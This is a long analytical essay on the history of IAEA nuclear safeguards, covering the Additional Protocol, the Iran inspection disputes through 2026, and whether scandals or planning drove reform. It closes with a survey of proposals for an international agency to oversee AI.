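| Subject | Part 1: under existing agreements | Part 2: under the Additional Protocol |
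|---|---|---|
| Future plants | Design information once the state decides to build | Outline of approved nuclear plans for the next ten years |
| Mines and ore-processing plants | No change | Reports, and visits by inspectors |
| Declared nuclear sites | More unannounced inspections, within the usual limits on access | Short-notice access to any building |
| Environmental sampling | Wherever inspectors already have access | Other locations too |
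| Sensitive equipment | Voluntary reports of exports | Compulsory reports of exports |
| Research without nuclear material | No change | Descriptions of the work, and access in some cases |

The division let the agency start using new methods without waiting for a treaty, but critics of its authority later used its request for new powers as an argument against it.

### Committee 24

On 6 May 1996 the Secretariat sent the Board a draft protocol. Governments had already dropped some ideas by then, including a proposal to verify certain imports, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The Board gave the draft to a committee open to member states, usually called Committee 24, which met in four sessions from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in a special session on 15 May 1997.

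Mayhew credits this speed to delegates who kept political quarrels out of a technical negotiation. That is only partly convincing, because deciding which laboratories must admit inspectors is political however technical the wording. Rosenthal and colleagues give more weight to American leadership and the Secretariat's preparation. They also say that Iraq, after its defeat, could no longer influence the agency's debates, and that the Board could not have approved the text if the nuclear-weapon states had not accepted some of the measures themselves.

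### Wider declarations

Under the 1971 model, a state reports its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Article 2 of the Protocol also requires the state to describe the use of every building on each nuclear site. The state must list its uranium mines, its larger stocks of ore concentrate and the material that the IAEA has exempted from routine checks. It must also describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government runs or funds, even if the research involves no nuclear material.

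A separate list covers 15 kinds of manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling electromagnetic separators and building hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. About half the entries concern enrichment. The state has 180 days to send its first declaration and updates most of it every year.

A government planning to cheat will leave its secret plant out of these reports too, but the reports still give inspectors much more to compare. If a country declares a factory making centrifuge parts but no enrichment plant, or mines more uranium than its reactors could use, it has to explain why.

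The duty to declare can also lead states to disclose past work. South Korea's Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August, while preparing its first declaration, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but routine inspections had not revealed the experiments.

### Access at 24 hours' notice, or two

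The Protocol calls its new visits "complementary access". The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

Under such a rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha in the 1980s could have checked the reactor fuel and then asked to see a laboratory across the road on two hours' notice. That is too little time to strip out enrichment equipment and clean a room so thoroughly that swipe samples would pick up no traces.

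Inspectors need different grounds to request access to different places. They may visit a nuclear site or a mine just to check that nothing is undeclared. To visit a factory on the manufacturing list, or a research laboratory without nuclear material, they need a question to resolve or an inconsistency in what the state has reported. They normally have to let the state explain it first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

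The IAEA can also ask to take samples at a specific place anywhere else in the country, again to resolve a question. Inspectors begin with environmental samples and may use other methods, such as radiation detectors, only if the results do not settle the matter. This rule would have covered Tarmiya, Iraq's undeclared enrichment plant. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to suspect the site, but they could have sought access without first going through the formal procedure for a special inspection.

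The IAEA explained in a 2002 booklet that a government unable to provide access to some of these places must make "every reasonable effort", without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means. This provision was partly a concession to countries whose constitutions protect private property from searches, but a reluctant government can also use it as an excuse to deny access.

Article 7 provides for managed access, which lets a state ask to arrange a visit so that inspectors do not see a company's confidential technology or information that would help somebody make a bomb. A state can also ask for it for reasons of safety or the physical security of the site. The operator might cover a control panel or choose the route through a building. But the arrangements must not stop the inspectors from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material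 or activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already included a similar procedure.

Some of the most useful clauses are administrative. Short-notice inspections are of little use if an inspector has to wait a month for a visa, so a state must issue visas valid for several entries over at least a year. If the state does not object to a proposed inspector within three months, the agency can treat that person as accepted. The state can still reject individuals, as it could in 1961, but it can no longer block them by failing to respond.

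### What governments bargained away

Industrial countries wanted to limit the burden on their companies, and this is clearest in the final text's lists of equipment. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment and that inspectors verify them. The Protocol requires regular reports only of exports. An importing state has to confirm a purchase if the agency asks, but nobody checks the trade systematically. Manufacturers report the scale of their operations but not what they produce.

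Neither list includes dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, or equipment for building the bomb itself. If Iraq had been bound by the Protocol and obeyed it, it would have had to declare its manufacture of centrifuge rotors and electromagnetic separators, but not its work on bomb components or its general-purpose machine tools. Inspectors therefore have little right to information about the last stage of a weapons programme. The omission is defensible because dual-use machine tools are in factories everywhere, and listing them would have created more paperwork than the agency could handle.

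Governments also made sure that the new visits would not become routine. Under Article 4, the IAEA may not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Article 9 provides for sampling over wide areas, like the Action Team's sampling along Iraq's rivers, but the IAEA may not ask for it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures. The rules are looser for private research than for government research. A state need only make every reasonable effort to report private research, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste treatment.

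The nuclear-weapon states kept most of their old privileges. The United States accepted all the measures but reserved the right to exclude anything touching on national security. China and Russia accepted only measures that could provide information about nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. India later negotiated its own version. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocols of the five nuclear-weapon states and India as significantly different from the model.

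### Why it stayed voluntary

The NPT requires a safeguards agreement but not a supplement to it. The Board could write a supplement, but it could not bind governments to new duties without their consent. Some governments still wanted to make the Protocol compulsory. Mayhew reports that those who insisted on a voluntary text wanted to make sure it passed, and did not object to its contents.

They were probably right about its chances. A compulsory Protocol would have revived the old complaint that countries without the bomb carried all the duties, and a single determined group could have held up the text for years. The drawback was that the governments with the most to hide could decline. The Protocol is voluntary only in the sense that a state is free not to join. Once a state has brought it into force, the obligations are as binding as those of any other treaty.

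### The broader conclusion

Each year, the IAEA tries to reach a conclusion about the material it has been checking in every country with a safeguards agreement. For a country with a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force, it can go further and conclude that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion.

To draw the broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, the IAEA must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, samples, satellite images, trade reports and published research to find inconsistencies. They also examine how that particular state could obtain material for a bomb.

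A state does not receive the conclusion automatically when it signs the Protocol, and the evaluation often takes years. For 2001, the IAEA reached it for nine states. For 2024, the IAEA reported reaching it for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the declared material was still in peaceful use.

A finding of "no indication" is weaker than proof that nothing exists, but much stronger than what the agency could conclude about Iraq in 1990. Its strength depends on how hard the agency looked and how much it could see. Unlike the results of sampling plutonium cans, it can't be calculated as a probability.

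States also get a practical benefit. If inspectors are fairly confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, they can check its spent fuel less often, because diverted fuel would be of little use to it. The IAEA began developing this approach, called "integrated safeguards", soon after 1997, and the Board accepted the framework in 2002. Under it, inspectors can generally allow a year to detect a diversion of spent fuel, instead of the usual three months. This was one answer to the governments that had asked in 1993 where the savings would come from.

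### Who joined and who did not

States were slow to adopt the Protocol at first. In December 1999 eight Protocols were in force. By September 2002, 64 states had signed and 27 were applying the Protocol. By the IAEA's count, 144 states had one in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India.

Relatively few countries still lack an Additional Protocol in force, and most of them have little or no nuclear activity, but a few have more. In March 2009, only six non-nuclear NPT members with more than one nuclear facility lacked a Protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico brought one into force in 2011. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Argentina, Brazil, Egypt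 and Iran also still had none in force, nor did Saudi Arabia, which plans to build power reactors. Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have no Protocol either.

Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has said it will not accept further obligations until the nuclear-armed states make progress on disarmament. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency. Egypt objects to taking on more duties while its neighbour Israel does not accept comprehensive inspections. Both arguments are about fairness more than the Protocol's contents, and neither is a reason to suspect a bomb programme. Still, without the Protocol, the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion for any of these countries.

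### Iran: a Protocol applied and then dropped

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear plants, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed enrichment work and other activities for nearly two decades. Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003, during negotiations with Britain, France and Germany, and agreed to act as if it were in force. Iran never ratified the Protocol, and stopped applying it when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

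The Council demanded that Iran stop certain nuclear activities and, when it did not, imposed a series of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and began applying the Protocol again in January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol for the second time.

During that interval, in 2019, inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Iran had never declared, and found particles of processed uranium. In January 2020 they asked for access to two more undeclared places. Iran refused for months but let them in after the Board called on it to co-operate, and the samples taken there also contained traces of uranium. Without the Protocol, the agency would probably have had to demand special inspections, which it had not done in any state since North Korea.

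After February 2021 the agency could no longer make such visits, and it still had no credible explanation for the traces. The Board eventually asked for a full assessment. Director General Rafael Grossi's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared material in some of the work. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

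The legal basis for that finding was Iran's older comprehensive agreement, although the Protocol had helped inspectors gather the evidence. Iran could lawfully stop applying the Protocol, which it had never ratified, but the older agreement remained binding and required it to declare its uranium.

A dispute over the 1992 design rule followed the same pattern. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old 180-day version. Two years later it disclosed an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow and said it had not been required to notify the agency earlier. The IAEA held that no state could drop the rule on its own. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when Iran was refusing to let inspectors visit another enrichment plant or see its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment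 plant, its report says* (2026).

### After the bombing

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined in later that month. Before the attacks, inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants. In late June Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

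The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the plants that had not been bombed, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP report, describes new hits on nuclear facilities, while Reuters reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. In June 2026 Grossi said that an interim deal between Washington and Tehran would give inspectors access. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had said the same week that there were no plans to grant it.

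On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the vote mainly to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites or update its reports on nuclear material, while the Associated Press emphasised the unexplained uranium traces. Both complaints concern material that Iran has not accounted for.

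The current gap in verification is the more dangerous one. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, at about 440 kilograms. That contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but nobody outside Iran has verified where it is for a year and a half. In November 2026, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr in the last quarter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

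Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States and Israel threaten new attacks, and that it has no guarantee against inspectors' information being used to help choose targets. The United States sits on the Board and is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The fear is reasonable, and other governments may also conclude that being open with inspectors could help an attacker. But Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends it in wartime, and Grossi has said that nothing technical prevents inspectors from going back.

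If Iran had ratified the Protocol, its withdrawal from it in 2021 would have been a breach. Ratification probably would not have kept inspectors in the country, because Iran has also stopped complying with an agreement that has bound it since 1974. The Board has now used its strongest measure short of suspending Iran's membership rights, and China and Russia can veto any new sanctions in the Security Council.

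## Was the order planned? Testing the record

If the founders of the IAEA planned its growth, documents written before the later steps should describe them. If scandals drove it, each step should follow an event that exposed a failure.

The table shows, for each of the five main steps, whether anyone had described it in writing at an earlier stage, whether a shock came just before it, and whether the content of the reform already existed before that shock. The last test matters because governments sometimes use a crisis to adopt an old proposal, which is different from learning something new. An old proposal counts as a plan only if somebody with the power to carry it out meant to do so later.

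| Step | Described in writing earlier? | Shock just before? | Content older than the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957: the Statute | No. The plans of 1946 led towards international ownership of plants | Soviet and British bomb tests (1949, 1952), when no inspection system existed to fail | Partly. The idea of inspection dates from 1945, the fuel bank from 1953 |
| 1961–1968: single-plant rules | Yes. The Statute authorised inspection, and the 1961 rules promised procedures for more kinds of plant | No failure of safeguards. The Cuban missile crisis (1962) may have helped to change the Soviet vote | Yes. The Secretariat had a draft by 1959 |
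| 1968–1972: the NPT and the model agreement | Partly. Thailand's clause of 1956 let a state offer all its activities for inspection | French and Chinese bomb tests (1960, 1964), but no failure of safeguards | Partly. Ireland first asked the UN to act in 1958, but negotiators wrote the inspection rules in 1970–71 |
| 1992: special inspections and early design reports | Partly. The 1971 model already provided for special inspections | Yes. Iraq (1991) | Special inspections, yes. Design reports at the planning stage, apparently not |
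| 1997: the Additional Protocol | No, apart from the broad access rights in the Statute | Yes. Iraq (1991) and North Korea (1993) | Partly. Intelligence services already used environmental sampling, but the Secretariat put the package together after 1991 |

Only the steps of 1992 and 1997 followed a failure of IAEA inspection, and in both cases it was largely the failure in Iraq. North Korea added to the pressure before 1997, but inspectors there had caught the false declaration themselves. The theory that scandals drive reform therefore rests mostly on Iraq. The move from safeguarding single plants to safeguarding whole countries was at least as large a change, and it came without any breach of safeguards. China's bomb test alarmed governments only ten months before the first American draft of the NPT, but Ireland had been asking for something like it since 1958.

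The planning theory fits the 1960s best, when the Board extended its rules to more kinds of plant, as it had promised. But officials were thinking only one step ahead, within an approach they had already chosen. No document from those years sets out a plan for extending safeguards from single plants to whole countries, and Thailand's clause only allowed for the possibility.

### Why the agency started weak

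The planning theory also requires that the founders chose a weak agency when they could have had a stronger one. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer writes that the negotiators of 1954–1956 could "obviously not" have made all members accept safeguards. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would have refused, and so would France and China, which wanted bombs of their own.

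He thinks a rule requiring safeguards on nuclear exports would also have failed, at least with some of these governments. Britain's weapons programme depended entirely on imported uranium, the French and American programmes depended on it heavily at first, and the Soviet programme depended on it to some extent. The governments building bombs did not want their own suppliers to start demanding inspections.

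So the founders seem to have taken as much as the nuclear powers would accept. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Roehrlich draws the same lesson from the whole history of non-proliferation: states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

The weakening of inspectors' rights is also evidence against a planned progression. Between 1956 and 1971 safeguards coverage grew, but access "at all times" shrank to routine visits to agreed points, and the agency went from having to consult a state about an inspector to needing its consent. Fischer saw the reforms of the 1990s as partly an attempt to restore such rights, which he thought was harder than writing them clearly at the start.

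### India's test and the exporters

India's nuclear test of May 1974 was the first big shock after the NPT came into force. When the Board met that June, every Governor who spoke, except India's, expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning the test. The Board had no IAEA agreement to enforce, because the CIRUS reactor was not subject to IAEA inspection. Canada, which had supplied the reactor under a bilateral agreement, said that India had broken that agreement, and India denied it.

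The governments that sold nuclear technology responded instead. In late 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and about 15 governments first met in London the following year. Under the guidelines they issued in 1977, exporters should require IAEA safeguards on any plant a buyer built with transferred technology, and should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fischer reports that authorised exports of both then stopped completely, although Iraq and Pakistan kept obtaining enrichment parts by other means.

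India was only one of the causes. After the oil price rise of 1973, American officials expected nuclear power to spread quickly through the developing world, and France and West Germany were preparing to sell the plants that worried those officials most.

The test had a small effect on safeguards agreements. The IAEA's agreements for planned sales to Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea included a new condition that a buyer who copied the imported technology put the copy under inspection too. The model agreement for NPT members stayed the same. That made sense, since India had exposed a weakness in the terms of supply, not in the counting of declared material. Changing export conditions was also easier, because fifteen sellers could settle them among themselves, whereas a new inspection duty would have needed the consent of the countries under inspection. At the 1980 NPT review conference, many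 buyers complained that the sellers' guidelines contradicted the treaty's promise of the fullest possible exchange of technology.

President Carter tried for something broader with the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Sixty-six countries attended at least some of its 133 meetings before it ended in February 1980. Carter hoped it would persuade other governments to give up separating plutonium. It did not, but it led the IAEA to study a system for storing plutonium internationally.

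That study is hard to reconcile with either theory. Since 1957, Article XII of the Statute had authorised the agency to hold surplus plutonium, and governments had recently been alarmed about plutonium, but they still could not agree to use this power. NPT members again recommended action on it at their 1985 review conference, and in 1990 the delegates drafting the next recommendations regretted the lack of progress.

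### What the 1981 strike changed

After Israel bombed the large French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, the argument was mainly about Israel. Security Council resolution 487, quoted in the London Review of Books (1991), called the bombing of a reactor under inspection a "serious threat to the entire safeguards regime". The IAEA's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel that September. A year later it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by a majority of two, and the American, British and most other Western delegations walked out. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, took no part in its work until February 1983, after Hans Blix confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

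The inspection rules did not change, though a former inspector had pointed out their weaknesses. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 1981, he noted that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. He argued that advance notice and inspectors' limited authority gave a government many chances to move material to places not subject to inspection. He thought inspections were essential and wanted some of the limits removed.

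That December, Gruemm replied on behalf of the safeguards department in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He complained that journalists did not understand the technicalities, and wrote that the agency had prepared for a real diversion or a false alarm but had never imagined an attack on a reactor.

Gruemm was probably right that inspectors would have noticed Iraq making plutonium in that reactor. But the former inspector was right that the larger weakness was all the places inspectors could not visit.

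French and Iraqi experts made one attempt to strengthen safeguards in Iraq itself. They discussed additional measures for a replacement reactor, according to a telegram from Baghdad in *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), a British Foreign Office file. By December 1981 the talks were moving slowly, because Iraq seemed unsure where it wanted the reactor and what fuel it would use. Iraq had no such reactor running when the Gulf War began.

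The agency nearly lost its main funder over the raid, but the rules stayed the same. Little followed because Iraq was an NPT member in good standing, and nobody had proved that it was cheating. The Board treated the raid as an attack on safeguards, and people defending the system against Israel's accusations had little reason to list its faults at the same time. The raid still has to be included when testing the shock theory, because a test that counts only the shocks that led to reform will always support the theory.

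### What governments had drafted before Iraq

The fourth NPT review conference opened in Geneva on 20 August 1990, less than three weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait and well before inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. It ended without a final declaration, which *Parties to Non-Proliferation Treaty unable to agree on a final declaration* attributes mainly to a dispute over a commitment to an early ban on nuclear testing. The delegates had drafted recommendations on safeguards, and 23 governments, including Egypt, Mexico, Japan and Poland, asked the IAEA to circulate the text so that it would not be lost.

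The IAEA's *Fourth NPT Review Conference* (1990) reprints those drafts. In them, the delegates urged the agency "not to hesitate to take full advantage of its rights", named special inspections as one of those rights, and asked for a study of how such inspections would work. They also suggested trying inspections at random times or places, asked states to make it easier for inspectors to get visas, and called for co-ordinated export controls on relevant equipment and materials missing from the existing lists.

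At the same conference West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, surprised many of his Western European colleagues by announcing that his country would sell nuclear plant and material only to countries that accepted inspection of their whole nuclear programme or were already nuclear powers. Their governments adopted the same condition within two or three years, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made it a rule.

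Many of the early safeguards reforms after 1991 had therefore already been written down. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, which governments had very nearly agreed to affirm 17 months before. Mayhew thinks it conceivable that some of the measures could have gone ahead without the shocks. That seems plausible for special inspections, although the plutonium recommendation shows that review conferences can ask for the same thing for years without getting it.

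The drafts fall far short of the Additional Protocol, though. The delegates were broadly content with the system. They noted "with satisfaction" that the IAEA had found no diversion of a significant amount of material, and affirmed that safeguards provided assurance that states were keeping their promises. They asked for better use of existing powers, but not for swipe samples, declarations from factories that handle no nuclear material, or visits to those factories at a day's notice. Governments later learned from Iraq that the IAEA could accurately report finding no diversion in a country that was building a bomb, and the Protocol was largely a response to that discovery.

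### A repair without a scandal

The 2005 revision of the small quantities protocol, which is for countries with almost no nuclear material, is the best evidence that safeguards can improve without a scandal. Under the old version, a country qualified if it had no material in a nuclear plant and held less than certain amounts, such as one kilogram of plutonium or, in broad terms, ten tonnes of natural uranium.

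Such a country did not have to send an initial report, and the IAEA could not inspect it, so the agency could not check whether the country qualified when it signed or still qualified ten years later.

The Secretariat had informally discussed the weakness in small quantities protocols during Programme 93+2 in the mid-1990s, but raised it formally with the Board only in its safeguards report for 2003. In May 2005 the Director General proposed that the Board either stop approving these protocols or approve a stricter version. The Board agreed in June that there was a weakness and chose the stricter version in September. Countries that adopt it must report their nuclear material and allow inspections, and their exemption from most safeguards procedures ends when they decide to build a nuclear plant.

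The debate records show that governments knew how this decision was unusual. According to Mayhew, they discussed whether to act purely because the Secretariat had found a structural weakness, "rather than waiting for a country-specific problem to appear". They decided to act, with little argument.

Still, the case is modest. Iraq had already shown that small amounts of uranium could be useful in weapons research, so the change was not entirely independent of that shock. The Secretariat took about ten years to move from informal discussion to a decision. The change also imposed very little burden, because it mainly affected countries with hardly any nuclear industry to inspect, and governments with large industries had no reason to resist it. Even so, when Mayhew wrote, 26 states had neither amended nor given up the old version.

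### Committee 25

In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted on television that he had run a smuggling network for nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special committee of the IAEA's Board to focus on safeguards and verification. Under the shock theory, the proposal should have worked, because governments had just learned that private dealers could supply enrichment technology, and Iran's concealed enrichment work had come to light shortly before.

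The Board created the committee, usually called Committee 25, only in June 2005, and many governments attached conditions. Bush had wanted it limited to governments "in good standing", but the Board opened it to every member state. The committee had two years, could only make recommendations, and could not reopen what governments had decided in the 1990s.

The Secretariat's proposals were mostly unthreatening. It asked for more laboratory capacity to analyse environmental samples, better access to satellite images, and voluntary reports from states on suspicious purchase inquiries and exports they had refused. Delegates worried about the cost of the laboratories. Some wanted working groups for the technical questions, but others blocked them. In February 2007, at the eleventh meeting, the chairperson reported that the members had been unable to agree on the wording of any recommendation.

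Mayhew gives several reasons. The NPT review conference of May 2005 had left many non-nuclear-weapon states angry about slow disarmament, and developing countries resisted anything that looked like a new obligation. The 2003 American invasion of Iraq had made a committee proposed by Washington suspect from the start. Nobody had defined the problem the committee was supposed to solve, and near the end delegates were still asking for a programme of work.

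The committee that finished the Additional Protocol started in 1996 with a complete draft, after five years of studies and field trials. It also met after a broad coalition had defeated Iraq in war, whereas Committee 25 met after a war that had divided its members. Comparing two committees cannot establish which difference mattered more, but it makes it hard to believe that an alarming revelation is enough to strengthen safeguards.

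Mayhew classifies Committee 25 as "proactive" because a member state proposed it to prevent future trouble. That label is doubtful, since Bush announced the committee seven days after Khan's confession. If the committee was a reaction, it is a case of a shock failing to produce reform rather than of foresight failing.

### Fischer's pattern and Mayhew's verdict

Fischer concluded in 1997 that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well, and let it do more when things went badly. He cited the violations by Iraq and North Korea and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

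Chernobyl fits the pattern. Since the late 1960s the Secretariat had tried from time to time, without success, to interest the nuclear industry in an international convention on power plant safety. The 1986 disaster made the idea acceptable. Within months governments agreed on conventions on early warning and emergency help, and a general Convention on Nuclear Safety came into effect in October 1996.

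Later events fit less well. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the Secretariat proposed that states formally commit to accepting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes this and finds that members resisted major changes more successfully after the American and Japanese accidents than after the more traumatic one at Chernobyl. Even the safety convention gave the IAEA no legal power to make rules or check compliance.

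Fischer's own earlier writing is also evidence against his pattern, in which governments widen the agency's role only when things go badly. His 1987 essay describes 1964 to 1971 as a time of confidence, when the Cold War was easing, orders for power reactors were surging and governments began to take the agency more seriously. In those years the IAEA launched both its single-plant system and its system for whole countries. The pattern fits the 1980s and 1990s better than the 1960s, when the superpowers were worried about West Germany and had begun to co-operate.

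Mayhew's verdict is sounder for being mixed. He judges that governments were reacting to events from 1991 to 1997. He thinks the integrated safeguards of 1998–2002, which allowed inspectors to relax some older checks where the Protocol applied, combined reaction and foresight. He considers the 2005 change to small quantities protocols plainly forward-looking. He attributes success mostly to long consultation between the Secretariat and governments, and less to whether a scandal had come first.

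That may overrate consultation a little. Governments consult at length even on reforms they are already inclined to accept, and he relied on minutes of meetings, in which delegates seldom explain why their governments changed position.

### Habits that outlasted the rules

Political scientists have two terms for histories like this one. A critical juncture is a short period when the usual constraints loosen, so people's choices have lasting effects. Path dependence means that an early choice becomes harder to reverse as people build on it.

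Path dependence helps explain why the IAEA kept inspecting plant by plant under the NPT, which neither plans nor shocks explain. Bytchkov and Carlson describe how the agency adapted its approach from the 1960s for the treaty and kept it until about 2000. The new agreements covered whole countries, but inspectors still looked for the loss of one significant quantity from a single plant, and drew their conclusions area by area within each plant. The agency also counted Iraq's fuel reactor by reactor, which fits this habit. Someone designing inspection for a whole country from scratch would probably not have done it this way. Limited money and the industrial countries' dislike of intrusive visits also pushed the agency in this direction.

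Calling 1991 a critical juncture adds less, because a critical juncture can be identified only after its effects are known. The term is useful mainly because it prompts us to look beyond Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues also credit the 1997 agreement to a run of good news. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, China and France joined in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil were setting up a system to inspect each other. There was no similar run of good news in 2005.

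### How far one history can go

The strict version of the planning theory, in which the founders chose a weak agency in order to strengthen it later, does not hold up. Nobody has produced a document showing such a plan, and the strongest evidence suggests that the nuclear powers forced the weakness on the founders. A looser version does hold up, because some officials left room for growth and their successors used clauses from 1956 and 1971 that had looked unimportant at the time.

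The shock theory also fails as a general rule. India's test changed the export trade, but Israel's raid barely changed the rules, and the committee formed after the Khan affair reached no agreement. No failure of safeguards prompted governments to extend inspection to whole countries. But the theory holds for Iraq, since without the discoveries of 1991 industrial countries would probably not have agreed to let inspectors into factories that held no nuclear material.

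A narrower claim than either theory best fits all these cases. Shocks often determined when governments acted, and the measures they adopted came largely from existing drafts, powers and techniques, provided someone had worked these into a text that the main objectors could accept.

The history of one agency can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. It has only five main steps, each built on the one before, and two of them share a single cause. We can't know how the 1990s would have gone without the Gulf War. Several of the best witnesses, including Fischer, spent their careers inside the system they describe.

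The IAEA's record also does not establish that an inspectorate has to start weak. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote detailed inspection rights into the treaty from the beginning. Any member can demand an inspection of another's site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But those negotiators could learn from the IAEA's mistakes, so the convention is not an independent case.

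There is also a selection problem, because people study safeguards as an example of growth only because safeguards grew. The fuel bank and the right to hold surplus plutonium began in the same Statute, just as weakly, and 40 years later they had hardly grown at all. Anyone who hopes that inspection of another technology, such as AI, could grow as safeguards did should count those cases too.

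## What proposals for an IAEA for AI leave out

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich recounts. Academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, soon called for an "IAEA for AI", most of them without much detail. More detailed designs have appeared since, and in 2026 governments began asking for an international body. But few of the proposals deal with the problems that took the IAEA 40 years to work through.

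### Altman, Belfield and the United Nations

Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), he said that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to co-ordinate AI, and that such a body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. He did not say whether it would carry out inspections.

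In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Norway and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

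On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks. He named nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because their makers were held accountable. Independent oversight could mean an agency with inspectors or a much weaker arrangement.

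*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the most complete designs. It covers "frontier" AI, the models that take the most computing power to train. An International AI Agency would write standards for training and releasing these models, monitor compliance, and help countries share the benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would stop its members from selling large quantities of advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.

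Rafael Grossi, the current head of the IAEA, said in July 2026 that AI was too complex for anyone to put what happens in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and pretend to manage it. He preferred common criteria and work with the leading companies to secure some minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company (RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026)). Steiner's *Von Wien nach New York?* (2026) had reported in June that Grossi hoped to become UN Secretary-General, which gave him reason not to alarm any large government. His objection is a good one against a body that tries to govern all of AI, but it has less force against one that checks a few dozen enormous data centres.

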